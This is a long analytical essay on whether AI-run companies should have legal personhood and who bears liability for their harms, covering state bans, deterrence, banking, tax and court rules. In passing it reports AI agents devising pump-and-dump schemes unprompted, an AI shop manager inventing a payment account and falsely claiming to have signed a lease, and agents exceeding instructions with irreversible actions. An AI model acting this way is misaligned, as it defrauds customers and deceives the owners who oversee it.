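The model of a sale assumes that a court always catches the cheat. If the chance of being caught is *p*, cheating an honest partner yields an expected 2*p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 − 3*p*, which is more than the 3 from an honest sale whenever *p* is below two-thirds. A cheat that is caught might also lose all its future trade, and this is the best reason to think that property would discourage ordinary crime. But the loss deters an AI only if it cannot start again under another name, so the argument depends on solving the problem of thick identity.

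The prospect of future trade also protects only the people an AI wants to keep dealing with. An AI that defrauds a pensioner it would never have dealt with again loses no future business from them, so only the law or the risk to its reputation could deter it. Property can even provide the means for a crime. Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI agents trained to trade shares developed "pump-and-dump" schemes, in which a trader pushes up a share's price and then sells, although nobody had asked them to. Rights of contract and property could therefore make an AI less likely to start a war while giving it more opportunities for fraud.

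### Whether people could take the rights back

Hoel and Aguirre object that AI systems would use their rights to gain more rights until people lost control. This objection applies to property rights because property brings wealth and influence. Salib and Goldstein accept that granting rights too early might create a point of no return, but they reply that if AI systems tried to seize power and failed, people would unite to override those rights. This is a weak answer to Hoel and Aguirre, who fear a gradual loss of control that might never include such an obvious warning.

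*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* offers a better answer to Yoshua Bengio, Yuval Noah Harari, Mustafa Suleyman and Max Tegmark, who worry that AI rights would prevent people from switching off a dangerous system. Because governments can dissolve companies, an AI that held its rights through one would have no permanent claim to them. Switching off an AI would conflict with a right to exist only if the law recognised the AI as a natural person. Even then, a government could suspend the AI and save its weights and current state, much as it can quarantine people or detain them before trial. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify.

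This answers the legal part of Hoel and Aguirre's objection but not the practical part, because a rich AI-run company might persuade legislators not to use their powers. The power to dissolve companies could also undermine the incentive that Salib and Goldstein want to create. If officials could close an A-corp whenever they liked, its manager could not count on future trade. The incentive would be stronger if the state could dissolve an A-corp only for proven wrongdoing, because an honest company could then expect to keep trading.

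## The view that people should stay liable and no new legal person is needed

Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, accepts that any state could make an AI system a legal person. He argues that no state has to, and that none should yet, because the people behind the system could then shift blame onto it. Salib and Goldstein want the AI itself to have something to lose, whereas Chesterman would rather keep the pressure on the people who make, own and use it, because they already have something to lose.

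The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made a similar case in 2017, in *Of, for, and by the People*. They concluded that legal personality for AI was morally unnecessary and legally troublesome, mainly because "electronic persons" would be hard to hold to account. Chesterman draws on their paper when he says that awarding damages against a machine that owns nothing is an "empty formality".

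One reply is that the AI could have its own money. But someone would have to provide it, and the less they provided, the less they could lose.

Chesterman also observes that nearly all the artificial persons the law already recognises are groups of human beings. He lists a few exceptions, including Indian temples and a New Zealand river, but even these may involve people. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) points out that the legal person in a river case is an organisation connected to a group of humans, not the river itself. This dependence on human groups is a good reason not to treat companies as a precedent for making software a person. It also counts against Bayern's memberless LLC, which is a company but not a group of people.

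### Whom the law can already reach

According to Alexander and colleagues, AI systems are objects in law wherever the law has settled their status, and a person is normally responsible for an object's effects. If Luna wrongly promised a customer a refund, the customer would claim against Andon Labs. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

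If Luna stocked a faulty heater that burned somebody, the victim could sue Andon Labs for negligence, arguing that it failed to take reasonable care by letting Luna choose electrical goods unchecked. A supplier of AI software may be liable too. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California allowed a claim that Workday, rather than the software it sells for screening job applicants, had acted as an agent for employers.

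A victim might also use product liability law to sue the AI's maker over a defect in the product. Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, says in Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* that some American states leave it unclear whether a chatbot is a product or a service, although the two have very different liability rules. He thinks settling this would make the rules clearer for everybody.

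Chesterman wants to strengthen these existing routes. He would require strict duties of oversight, money set aside to cover harm, and traceable code. He would let an AI system trade or manage deliveries on a person's behalf, but never in its own name. He would even allow special company structures for AI if necessary, provided that any limit on liability was transparent and followed the rules that bind other companies. He therefore disagrees with Delaware's officials about how much protection owners should get, as well as about whether to create a new form of company.

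### What became of Europe's "electronic persons"

In a February 2017 resolution, the European Parliament listed electronic personality as a long-term possibility, after more conventional ideas such as compulsory insurance for some kinds of robot, a compensation fund for damage that insurance did not cover, and a registration number linking each robot to its fund. Parliament only asked the European Commission to consider these options, so the resolution gave no robot any legal status.

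In April 2018 more than 150 experts published an open letter urging the Commission to reject the idea. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the Commission reported that AI systems did not need legal personality, because the law could attribute the harm they caused to existing persons or bodies. Parliament changed course in October 2020, when it asked for legislation on AI liability to start from the position that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience.

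The European Union reformed product liability instead. Its 2024 directive treats software as a product, and member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after release. A developer will therefore find it harder to argue that a system was safe when it was sold and only later learned to cause harm.

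The directive mainly covers injury to individuals and damage to their property or data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not help a supplier that an AI-run company had cheated out of payment. The Commission had also proposed a law to help victims prove fault in cases involving AI, but abandoned it in 2025. Europe has therefore followed Chesterman's approach more fully for dangerous products than for fraud.

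### American states that bar AI personhood

Several American states have gone further than Chesterman by writing into law that AI is not a person. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts four states with such laws and 12 where bills have been introduced since 2022.

| State | Enacted | What the law provides |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 2022 | AI, animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood" |
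| North Dakota | April 2023 | A general definition of "person" for the state's legal code |
| Utah | 2024 | A governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI and many other things |
| Tennessee | April 2026 | "Person" in the state's code does not include AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware or any machine |

The wording for Idaho and Utah comes from Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), and the Tennessee summary comes from FastDemocracy (2025), a service that tracks state bills. Sources disagree on whether North Dakota's law is a ban. Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023) and AI Frontiers describe it as one, but Liebman says it only defines a term. The original bill would have prohibited personhood for both AI and corporations, but legislators removed the prohibition before passing the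 bill.

The earliest laws were not mainly about AI. Tammy Nichols, who sponsored Idaho's law, warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Newer bills focus on AI, and some of their sponsors give reasons similar to Chesterman's. Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, told Straight Arrow News that companies should not be able to shift the blame for accidents "onto the AI".

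Oklahoma's House passed that bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but it stalled in the Senate, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). Maynard hopes to revive some of his ideas. In June, The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) listed bills as pending in Ohio, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri. The last three bills copied their definitions and list of 11 prohibited categories from Utah's law. In Kentucky, Representative Adrielle Camuel is proposing a bill that would also stop anyone from using AI to avoid criminal liability, according to James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026).

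### What a ban catches

AI systems had no legal personality in these states before the bans, so the immediate effect is small. The bans mainly limit judges, who in American states can develop the law through their decisions. Under such a ban, a judge could not decide that a sufficiently capable AI should own property or be a defendant in its own right.

A ban might also prevent an AI from owning a company. If a state's LLC statute required every member to be a "person", a definition like Tennessee's would exclude software. This would rule out the Brooklyn clinic's idea of making an AI the managing member of an LLC.

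Hoel and Aguirre pointed out that a ban on legal personhood for AI would not stop software from running an ordinary company. As filed, Tennessee's *Senate Bill 837* (2025) expressly kept corporations, firms, companies and associations within the definition of "person". AI Frontiers suggests that somebody might set up an AI-run company to see how the AI responds to legal incentives.

Liebman cites an article by Linda Halsey, who argues that Idaho's ban on legal personality for AI conflicts with the legal personality of "autonomous corporations" and that the state should repeal the ban. A court could avoid that conflict by distinguishing the company from its software, because a company that takes orders from AI is not itself an AI system.

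Ohio's House Bill 469 comes closer to regulating AI-run companies. According to the legislature's official summary, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), the bill would prohibit an AI system from holding a leadership position in a business entity. This would apply to software with the title of manager, but perhaps not to Bayern's technique, which gives the software no office. To be sure of covering it, Ohio would need to prohibit AI from controlling a company as well as from holding a position in one.

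Declaring that AI is not a person also does not determine who should pay for the harm. Ohio's bill tries to answer this, but accounts of it differ. Strohacker writes that it would make users liable, while Signal Akron reports that it would make developers responsible for any direct or indirect harm. If Strohacker is right, a small shop could be liable for harm caused by a model that somebody else developed.

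The Regulatory Review article mainly criticizes the bans for being permanent. None has an expiry date, and none requires a review if the science changes. The article proposes limiting the bans to ten years, during which companies still couldn't blame their software. Chesterman would probably accept that, because he rejects legal personality for today's AI but would reconsider it for a system that showed sustained consciousness, empathy and accountability.

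### California's rule against blaming the AI

California has taken a more direct approach with AB 316, a law in force since 1 January 2026. Markovic explains that it bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from answering a claim for harm by arguing that the AI caused it on its own.

Suppose that Luna sent its customer list to a criminal posing as a supplier, and several customers lost money. If they sued Andon Labs, AB 316 would bar the company from arguing in its defence that Luna had acted without instructions. The customers would still have to show that Andon Labs owed them a duty of care and that its failure to meet that duty caused their loss. The company could also raise other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

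AB 316 removes one defense but does not make defendants liable regardless of fault. Andon Labs could not defend itself by saying that Luna did it, but it could argue that nobody could reasonably have expected Luna to do it. These two arguments could be hard to separate, because evidence of how independently Luna behaved might support both.

It also leaves limited liability in place. If Andon Labs had put the shop in a separate company with $20,000, that company could not avoid liability by blaming Luna, but its victims could recover no more than $20,000 from it. To recover the rest, they would need a claim against Andon Labs itself, perhaps for its own careless use of the AI.

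### Zucca's objection to limited liability

In a November 2026 paper, Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank explains why AI could make this problem much worse. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), he treats legal personality for AI as a grant of limited liability. He asks when owners and developers would still take efficient care, which means paying for any precaution that costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent.

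Owners can create AI entities at almost no cost, so they can split one business into many companies with little money in each. In a hypothetical example, an owner has $10 million of capital and 100 online shops, all run by the same AI model. An accident at any shop causes $1 million of harm.

| Invented example | One company with $10 million | 100 companies with $100,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Accident at one shop | Company pays $1 million; victim loses nothing | Company pays $100,000; victim loses $900,000 |
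| Model defect harms customers of all 100 shops | Company pays $10 million; victims lose $90 million | Companies pay $10 million; victims lose $90 million |

The owner has invested the same total either way, but splitting the business makes the victim of a single accident bear most of the loss. It also reduces the owner's reason to be careful. Suppose two shops have accidents each year, and testing that costs $500,000 would prevent one of the accidents. A single company would pay for the tests because they would save it $1 million, while the owner of 100 companies would skip them because they would save only $100,000.

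Requiring every company to hold at least $100,000 would not help, because all 100 companies already do. Delaware's draft sets such a minimum for each AIC separately. Making the companies larger would not help much either. If each had three shops and $300,000, the victim of one accident would still lose $700,000.

People have long done this with ordinary companies. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian injured by a New York taxi alleged that its owner had spread a fleet over ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that these allegations were not enough to make the owner pay personally. LoPucki's argument about copying implies that AI would make such splitting much easier.

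A large business can normally survive one bad shop because the others keep earning. But when a defect in the model makes every shop fail at once, even the single company cannot pay. Zucca concludes that the model's developer then makes the most important decision about safety. Under current liability rules, however, developers bear only a small fraction of the harm their defects cause.

In the same invented example, suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the model contains this defect, and the developer could remove it for $2 million. The expected harm is $10 million, so the repair is worthwhile. If the developer had to cover only 5 per cent of the $90 million that the shops could not pay, it would expect to pay $450,000 and would leave the defect alone. If it had to cover the full $90 million, it would expect to pay $9 million and would make the repair.

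Zucca takes the 5 per cent from securitisation, in which a lender bundles loans and sells them to investors. The lender must keep at least 5 per cent of the risk, so that it has some reason to lend carefully. He compares the developer to the lender and the victims to investors, except that the victims cannot work out what their risk is worth. He calculates that the developer would have to bear nearly all the loss that the companies using its model could not pay before it would take efficient care. If nobody could observe its safety work, it would have to bear the full harm.

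Capital rules borrowed from insurance may also miss these defects. Some insurers must hold enough capital to have a 99.5 per cent chance of staying solvent over a year, which allows them to fail about once in 200 years. If a model had a one-in-300 chance of a catastrophic defect each year and no other large risks, a developer under the same rule might not need any capital to cover that defect, and making it ten times rarer would then not reduce the developer's capital requirement.

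Zucca would let AI entities have limited liability if the law combined the liability of companies under common control. Zucca would also make developers pay for harm from defects in their models and hold capital for that purpose. In the example, combining the companies' liability would fully compensate the victim of a single accident, and developer liability would cover harm from the shared defect. It might still be hard to prove who caused the defect if a customer had retrained the model.

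Refusing to create an AIC or an A-corp does not prevent the splitting, because an owner can already put each shop in its own LLC. This is a gap in the case against new legal persons. Chesterman's requirement to set money aside could address it, but only if it applied to the whole group of companies and not to each one separately.

### Whether Delaware's shield would work

Delaware's draft is meant to shield the member from liability, as its main author, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, confirmed to Spotlight Delaware (2026). This is the kind of protection that worries Zucca. Ann Lipton, a professor of business law, doubts that an AIC would provide it, according to Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*. Jenkins objects to the shield itself, asking why anyone would want to protect "the owners of Skynet", the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films.

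There is good reason to share Lipton's doubt, because limited liability does not protect owners from claims over their own negligence. A victim could argue that the member of an AIC had carelessly chosen an unsafe agent, ignored a warning in its records or failed to shut it down. This claim would be about the member's own conduct, so it would not need the agency and instrumentality arguments that the draft excludes. If courts regularly accepted such claims, an AIC would offer its owner little more protection than an ordinary LLC.

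That result would suit Chesterman, but it would weaken Delaware's plan to attract AI businesses into a supervised form. If courts rejected these claims, the businesses would have a stronger reason to adopt that form, and their victims would depend on the company's capital for compensation.

### When no person seems to be at fault

The hardest cases for this view are those in which an AI system causes harm even though the people behind it were reasonably careful. AI Frontiers argues that if an advanced agent committed a crime on its own, a victim might be unable to prove that any particular person or company was at fault. Philosophers and lawyers call this a responsibility gap.

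Some researchers would give AI systems a few of the powers and duties of a legal person. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) treat legal personality as a bundle of powers and duties that societies can take apart to solve particular problems. A society could make an AI system answerable for its contracts without giving it a vote. This approach avoids debates about consciousness, but Leibo and colleagues still have to answer the objection that an AI system without money couldn't pay damages.

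*Law at the Speed of AI* suggests that the gap is smaller than it looks. In negligence law, a defendant usually has to foresee only the general kind of harm, not exactly how it will happen. Developers and users have already seen reports of agents that exceeded their instructions and took irreversible actions. A company that deploys an agent should therefore expect it to behave unpredictably and limit what it can do. The argument is persuasive for common failures such as unauthorised purchases, but less so for a type of harm that no AI system has caused before, or for a company that did limit its agent sensibly.

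Strict liability would cover those cases too, because the defendant must pay even if it took every reasonable precaution. Some legal systems already apply this rule to the owners of animals. If the law applied it to everyone who deploys an AI agent, victims would not need to search millions of decisions for somebody's mistake.

Under strict liability, the victim would still have to find out whose agent caused the harm, a problem Arbel and colleagues raise with their example of 17 copies and a group of short-lived helpers. The company might also be unable to pay. In the invented example, a small company liable without proof of fault would still have only $100,000 for a victim who had lost $1 million. Strict liability works best when agents are traceable and insurance is compulsory.

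Many businesses would buy insurance even if the law didn't require it. Gervais and Nay, writing in Technical.ly, note that companies routinely require their trading partners to carry a minimum amount of liability insurance, and think this would encourage an AI-run LLC to obey the law. But a stranger whom the company injures has no chance to insist on insurance beforehand, so only a legal requirement, like the one for car insurance, would reliably protect strangers.

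Insurers could also reward careful companies by charging less for agents with good records. Insurance works well when accidents happen independently. If each of the 100 shops had a 2 per cent chance each year of causing $1 million of harm, the insurer would expect to pay about $2 million a year and could charge each shop $20,000, plus its costs. A defect with a 2 per cent chance each year of causing that harm at all the shops at once has the same average cost, but the insurer might face a bill for $100 million in the first year. It would need far more capital, or it might exclude such defects, leaving developers or the state to cover the harm.

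*Law at the Speed of AI* warns that businesses may stop using AI agents if they cannot insure against strict liability. This would be a loss where the agents are useful and mostly safe, but it may be the right result for an agent that no insurer will cover at an affordable price.

Fraud is harder to insure than accidents. Insurers commonly refuse to pay for a customer's deliberate wrongdoing, and they would have to decide whether a fraud counts as deliberate when an AI agent devised it and nobody at the company knew.

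## What an AI-run company can do with contracts, banks and courts

The five views disagree about who should be responsible for an AI-run company, but they all assume that such a company could do business. Bayern and colleagues think an American company run by software could make contracts, own property, act as somebody's agent, sue and be sued. Kolt calls AI agents that use contracts and courts "consumers of law". In practice, the limits come mostly from those the company deals with. Banks, tax offices and courts all require a human at some stage, though some of these requirements are easy to meet.

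### Contracts

The 1999 Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is law in every American state except New York. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that a person uses to start an action or respond to a message without human review. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. A program can also form a contract with an individual, such as a shopper who clicks a button knowing that the click will complete an order.

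E-SIGN, a federal law passed in 2000, fills the gap in New York and covers interstate and foreign trade. Under it, a court cannot refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person who is to be bound. Andon Labs meets this condition when Luna orders candles, because it uses Luna to run its shop. In Bayern's self-owning LLC, the operating agreement would make the program's decisions the company's own. Software with no company or person behind it would fail the condition, because there would be nobody to bind.

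Neither law obliges anyone to deal with a program. UETA applies only when both sides have agreed to do business electronically, so a landlord can still insist on a signature in ink, as Andon Market's did. The two laws also don't make an illegal contract legal. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs ran Project Vend, an office shop managed by Claude. An engineer offered the shop a contract to buy a large quantity of onions at a later date for a price fixed in advance. Anthropic reported that the AI managers were keen until somebody pointed out that the United States has banned onion futures since 1958.

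In 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which legislatures can copy. Like UETA, it treats a contract as valid even if no human reviewed it. It is clearer than UETA about who a program's act is attributed to. The parties can settle this by agreement, and if they do not, the act is attributed to the person who uses the system to perform it.

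The model law also covers unexpected actions by a program. Suppose Luna ordered 40,000 candles instead of 40. The supplier could not rely on the order if Andon Labs could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that Andon Labs did not expect it. This rule works well when a human owner has expectations. In a company with no people, a judge would have to decide what the company expected, and might have only the program's own records as evidence.

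Courts have already ruled on mistakes made by programs. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, but the airline's policy did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada tried to blame the chatbot, but the tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation. Because the ruling was based on careless information on the airline's website, the tribunal did not have to decide whether a chatbot can make a contract.

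The Singapore Court of Appeal dealt with contracts between programs in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 used a program to trade on it. One day in 2017, a fault at Quoine cut the exchange off from outside prices. B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price for times when market data was missing, so the program sold ether at about 10 bitcoins each when the market price was about 0.04. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, arguing that they rested on an obvious mistake.

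Quoine lost. A mistake of this kind cancels a contract only if the other side knew about it, and a program cannot have knowledge in the legal sense. The majority therefore looked at what the programmer knew when writing the code, and found that the programmer had not foreseen anybody trading at that price by mistake. One judge dissented and would have asked how a reasonable trader would have seen the trades.

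The majority's method suits a program that always gives the same output for the same input, but it works poorly for Luna, because nobody at Anthropic or Andon Labs decided in advance what Luna would charge for a candle. The Delaware General Assembly's draft instead presumes that an AIC knows any fact that its AI agent "possesses, retains, or can derive from" its structure, abilities and training. An AIC in B2C2's position would probably have lost, since a capable model could easily work out that the price was absurd. But the presumption may go too far, because a large language model is trained on so much text that an AIC could be presumed to know almost anything in print, including an obscure safety warning about a heater it had sold.

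### Opening a bank account

American banks must carry out customer due diligence, which means finding out who a customer is and what the account is for. For companies, this includes identifying the people behind them. eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers* requires the bank to identify each individual, "if any", who owns at least 25 per cent of the company, and also "a single individual with significant responsibility to control, manage, or direct" it.

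The words "if any" appear only in the part about owners. Bayern's LLC with 1,000 members would have no owner to report, because each member would hold about 0.1 per cent. His pair of LLCs that own each other would have none to report either. In both cases, the company would still have to name somebody who controls it. The *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026), from the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), confirms that every company has between one and five beneficial owners for this purpose, and that the person in control is always one of them.

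FinCEN expects this person to be a senior official who is responsible for running the organisation and has access to information about its daily operations. Luna cannot be that person because it is not an individual. An AIC would have some difficulty too, since its manager must be an AI agent. It could name the individual who represents its member, but that person acts for the owner and might know little about the business. A cautious bank could refuse the account.

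A less cautious bank might not notice the problem. It may rely on what the company tells it unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on it. The person named does not have to visit the bank, and a photocopied driving licence can be enough to verify who they are. FinCEN forbids companies to name "nominees" or "straw men", but the bank does not have to investigate the company's ownership structure.

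LoPucki's evidence on nominee directors shows how a company might exploit this. Under their standard contracts, these directors take instructions from an "authorized person", and the client can end the appointment without giving a reason. Some also give the client a power of attorney to act in their name. An AI system could send the instructions by email. A nominee working this way would not meet FinCEN's standard, because someone who only follows instructions is not responsible for how the company is run, but the bank would have to ask a few more questions to find that out.

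Until February 2026, a bank had to identify a company's beneficial owners whenever the company opened a new account. Since then, FinCEN has required this only when the company first becomes a customer, when the bank learns facts that call the earlier answers into question, or when the bank's own risk procedures require it. So a founder could honestly open an account as the owner and manager of an LLC, then leave the company the following month with a program in charge. The bank would still have to watch for suspicious payments and update its records where the risk justified it, but if the payments looked normal, it might not discover for years that the founder had left.

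FinCEN proposed on 17 November 2026 to make this relief permanent. The proposal would also confirm that banks may ask about immigration status and permission to work, and would stop them from accepting an individual taxpayer number in place of a Social Security number (WilmerHale, *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection*, 2026). Comments are due by 19 January 2027. None of the three changes would remove the need to name an individual in control, and none deals with AI. The bank's question about who is in control has become more important because hardly anybody else asks it now that the government has eliminated most reporting of beneficial owners to the Treasury (Sanneh, *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements*, 2026).

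A company can borrow a little without naming anyone, because the rule exempts credit of up to $50,000 that a shop offers at the till for its goods, as well as some loans and leases for equipment. An AI-run shop might get its shelves and refrigerators this way, but it could not use the exemption to open an account for paying its suppliers.

### The tax number

A new American company needs an employer identification number from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) before it can open a bank account. It also needs the number to start a payroll, according to Nossaman's *EIN Kleine Komplikation* (2019). The application must name a "responsible party". The IRS's *Responsible parties and nominees* defines this as someone who owns or controls the entity and directly or indirectly manages its money and assets. As of late November 2026, the page required the responsible party to be "a person, not an entity",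 except for government bodies. An individual with authority to bind the company must also sign the form, according to the State of Connecticut's *IRS Information*.

The IRS rule is stricter than the bank rule for some of Bayern's designs. A person who is entitled to a company's property but has no authority to control it does not count as a responsible party, so the four passive members who have promised never to interfere with the program do not qualify. Andon Labs would meet the rule because its founders own the business and can overrule Luna.

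The responsible party can live abroad. An IRS staff procedure allows a foreign individual without a US taxpayer number to fill the role for an American company, so some of the people who might do this for a fee would be hard for American police to reach. The company must report a change of responsible party within 60 days. If the founder of a self-owning LLC withdrew, the LLC would have no qualified person to name on the form. It would keep its own taxpayer number and could go on using it, but it would be breaking the reporting rule.

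### Stablecoins and wallets

A program can keep cryptocurrency in a digital wallet without a bank, as Bayern's imagined vending machines would have done. Bitcoin's price changes too much for a shop to rely on, but a stablecoin keeps a steady value, usually one dollar, because its issuer holds reserves to back it. In 2025 the cryptocurrency company Coinbase released x402, a system that lets a program pay for an online service in stablecoins as part of an ordinary web request. An AI-run company that bought only data and computing power, and sold only to customers who paid in stablecoins, might not need a bank for its daily business.

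Luna's shop could not run on stablecoins alone, because its landlord, its suppliers and the tax authorities expect dollars. Federal wage rules also require employers to pay the minimum wage in cash or by something like a cheque that is worth its face value. To turn stablecoins into dollars, the company would normally use an exchange. Exchanges are not on FinCEN's list of institutions that must identify a person in control, but they must run anti-money-laundering programmes, and the large ones usually ask business customers who owns and runs them. The company could instead pay an individual to convert the money, but it would then depend again on a human who could steal it.

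Issuers can also freeze stablecoins. The GENIUS Act, which Congress passed in July 2025 and which takes effect by January 2027, requires American issuers to be technically able to freeze or seize coins when they receive a lawful order. Bitcoin has no issuer to receive such an order, so a company that holds it instead of stablecoins avoids this kind of freeze but has to accept an unsteady price.

Stablecoins would also be of little use to an AIC, because its minimum capital must be in cash or cash equivalents and stablecoins almost certainly do not qualify. The Delaware General Assembly's draft defines cash and cash equivalents as money, currency, balances in deposit accounts, and securities that mature within three months. Unless it held its capital in banknotes, an AIC would need an account with a bank or a securities broker, and both must identify a person in control of the company.

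### Trials with real money

In several trials since 2024, AI agents have managed money under names and accounts that people supplied. In the first phase of Project Vend, in spring 2025, Claude set prices, chose products and tracked a balance of about $1,000, which fell below $800 in a month. Andon Labs' staff stocked the shelves. Claude could not open an account to receive payments, and for a while it told customers to pay into one it had made up.

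A later version ran a vending machine in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom, with a second AI agent as its chief executive. Reporters gave the agents forged papers saying that the business was a Delaware public benefit corporation and that its board had suspended the chief executive's powers. The agents accepted the papers and gave away the machine's goods. The business ended with a loss of more than $1,000. Forged board minutes also fool people, but a human manager would probably have known who was on the board.

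The chatbot Truth Terminal came closer to having its own fortune. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin in 2024, and tokens from admirers later made its holdings worth over $1 million on paper. Its maker, Andy Ayrey, looked after the wallet, and by 2025 he was setting up a non-profit to hold the assets because the chatbot could not legally own them. Of the four cases, Andon Market gave an AI agent the most ordinary commercial powers, but its lease and bank account also depended on people.

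None of these agents formed the company or organisation it worked through, though an AI agent can easily fill in a registration form. The trials show that agents can run up losses, and sometimes make sales, with money that people give them, but not whether a bank would knowingly accept a company with nobody behind it as a customer.

### Going to court

American courts generally require a company to be represented by a licensed lawyer. The Supreme Court noted in *Rowland v. California Men's Colony* (1993) that this had been the rule for corporations in federal courts for most of two centuries. An individual may argue their own case, but anyone who argues a company's case is representing somebody else, which is the practice of law. The rule also gives judges someone to discipline, because a lawyer who signs a claim in federal court certifies that they have looked into the facts and the law,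 and a judge can fine them if they have not. An AI agent could draft the whole claim, but a lawyer would have to sign it and put their licence at risk.

Small claims courts often relax the rule that a company must appear through a lawyer, but this may not help a company without staff. California generally keeps lawyers out of these hearings and requires a company to send a regular employee, officer or director whose job is not solely to appear in small claims court. A company with only an AI manager could therefore be unable to pursue a supplier for $500.

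Somebody must also tell the lawyer what the company wants, including whether to settle. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer for an organisation takes instructions from its "duly authorized constituents", such as officers, directors, employees and shareholders. The official comment is written on the assumption that these are persons. In Bayern's LLC, the operating agreement could oblige the company to hire and instruct lawyers as the program directs, and a lawyer might accept that. But if the lawyer discovered that the program was committing fraud, the model rules would require them to report it to a higher authority in the organisation, and this company would not have one. Many lawyers would refuse such a client or resign.

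An AI-run company could testify in a lawsuit by hiring someone to study its records and answer for it. In a federal civil case, the other side can demand that a company provide a witness to answer questions before trial. The company may choose anyone who agrees to do it, and the witness must learn what the company knows or can reasonably find out. The person hired could not say from experience why the AI agent acted as it did, but a new employee testifying for an ordinary company often can't explain its past decisions from experience either.

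An AI agent cannot testify, because a witness must swear to tell the truth and a program cannot be punished for perjury, but its records can be evidence. A federal appeals court held in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015) that a location marked automatically by Google Earth was not hearsay, because the hearsay rule covers only statements by people. The side that relies on such a record must still show that the machine works reliably. A log of Luna's orders would probably pass this test, but Luna's explanations of those orders might not, because it falsely told a journalist that it had signed a lease.

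It is easier to sue an AI-run company than to help one sue. American states require companies to have a registered agent to receive lawsuits, and the agent can itself be a company. The Delaware General Assembly's draft sets stricter rules for AICs. Their agent must serve more than 50 other companies that are not AICs and keep an office in Delaware where an individual is generally present during business hours. The agent passes the papers on to both the AIC and the individual who represents its member, so a human receives them whatever the software does. If the agent cannot be found, the person suing can deliver the papers to the Secretary of State.

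An AIC can "sue and be sued" in its own name, but § 81-702 of the draft lets only the member, not the manager, start and pursue a case to enforce the AIC's rights. The draft gives no reason, but one likely reason is that a program could file lawsuits faster than courts could deal with them, which is what Yampolskiy and Hoel and Aguirre fear. The rule also means that somebody with money at stake must decide that a case is worth bringing. It doesn't cover who runs the AIC's defence when somebody sues it, so that may be left to the AI manager.

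The member owes the AIC duties of loyalty and care. But under this rule, if the member cheated the AIC, nobody could bring a claim on its behalf until a new member took over or the AIC was being wound up, when a court could appoint a receiver. Creditors can make the member pay in missing capital, but this remedy is narrower.

A company with no members might also be unable to use the federal courts for ordinary contract disputes. These courts hear claims under state law mainly when the two sides are citizens of different states. An LLC has the citizenship of its members, so one without members would have no citizenship. It would then have to sue in a state court, where a foreign company might expect less sympathy.

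### Constitutional rights without people

If courts treated an AI-run company like any other company, LoPucki writes, it would have constitutional rights to be free from unreasonable searches, to receive equal protection of the laws, to speak freely and to spend money on political campaigns. LoPucki argues that in practice these would be the algorithm's rights, because the algorithm would decide how to use them. An AI-run company with human owners could probably claim them all. If nobody owned the company, whether it could claim each right would depend on why American courts gave that right to companies.

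Some of these rights clearly come from the people in the company. In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), the Supreme Court protected companies against unreasonable searches partly because a corporation is "an association of individuals under an assumed name". *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014) allowed a family-owned chain of craft shops to refuse, on religious grounds, to pay for some kinds of contraception for its staff. The Court explained that companies are given rights to protect their people, and that without human beings companies "cannot do anything at all". Software has made that last statement doubtful, but under the Court's reasoning a company without people would still have no religion to protect.

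Companies' right to free speech also rests on the interests of listeners. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the Court struck down a limit on corporate spending in referendums because voters benefit from hearing an argument whoever makes it. On that reasoning, a company with no people in it could have a right to speak. *Citizens United* used this argument too, but it also described companies as "associations of citizens", which a memberless LLC is not.

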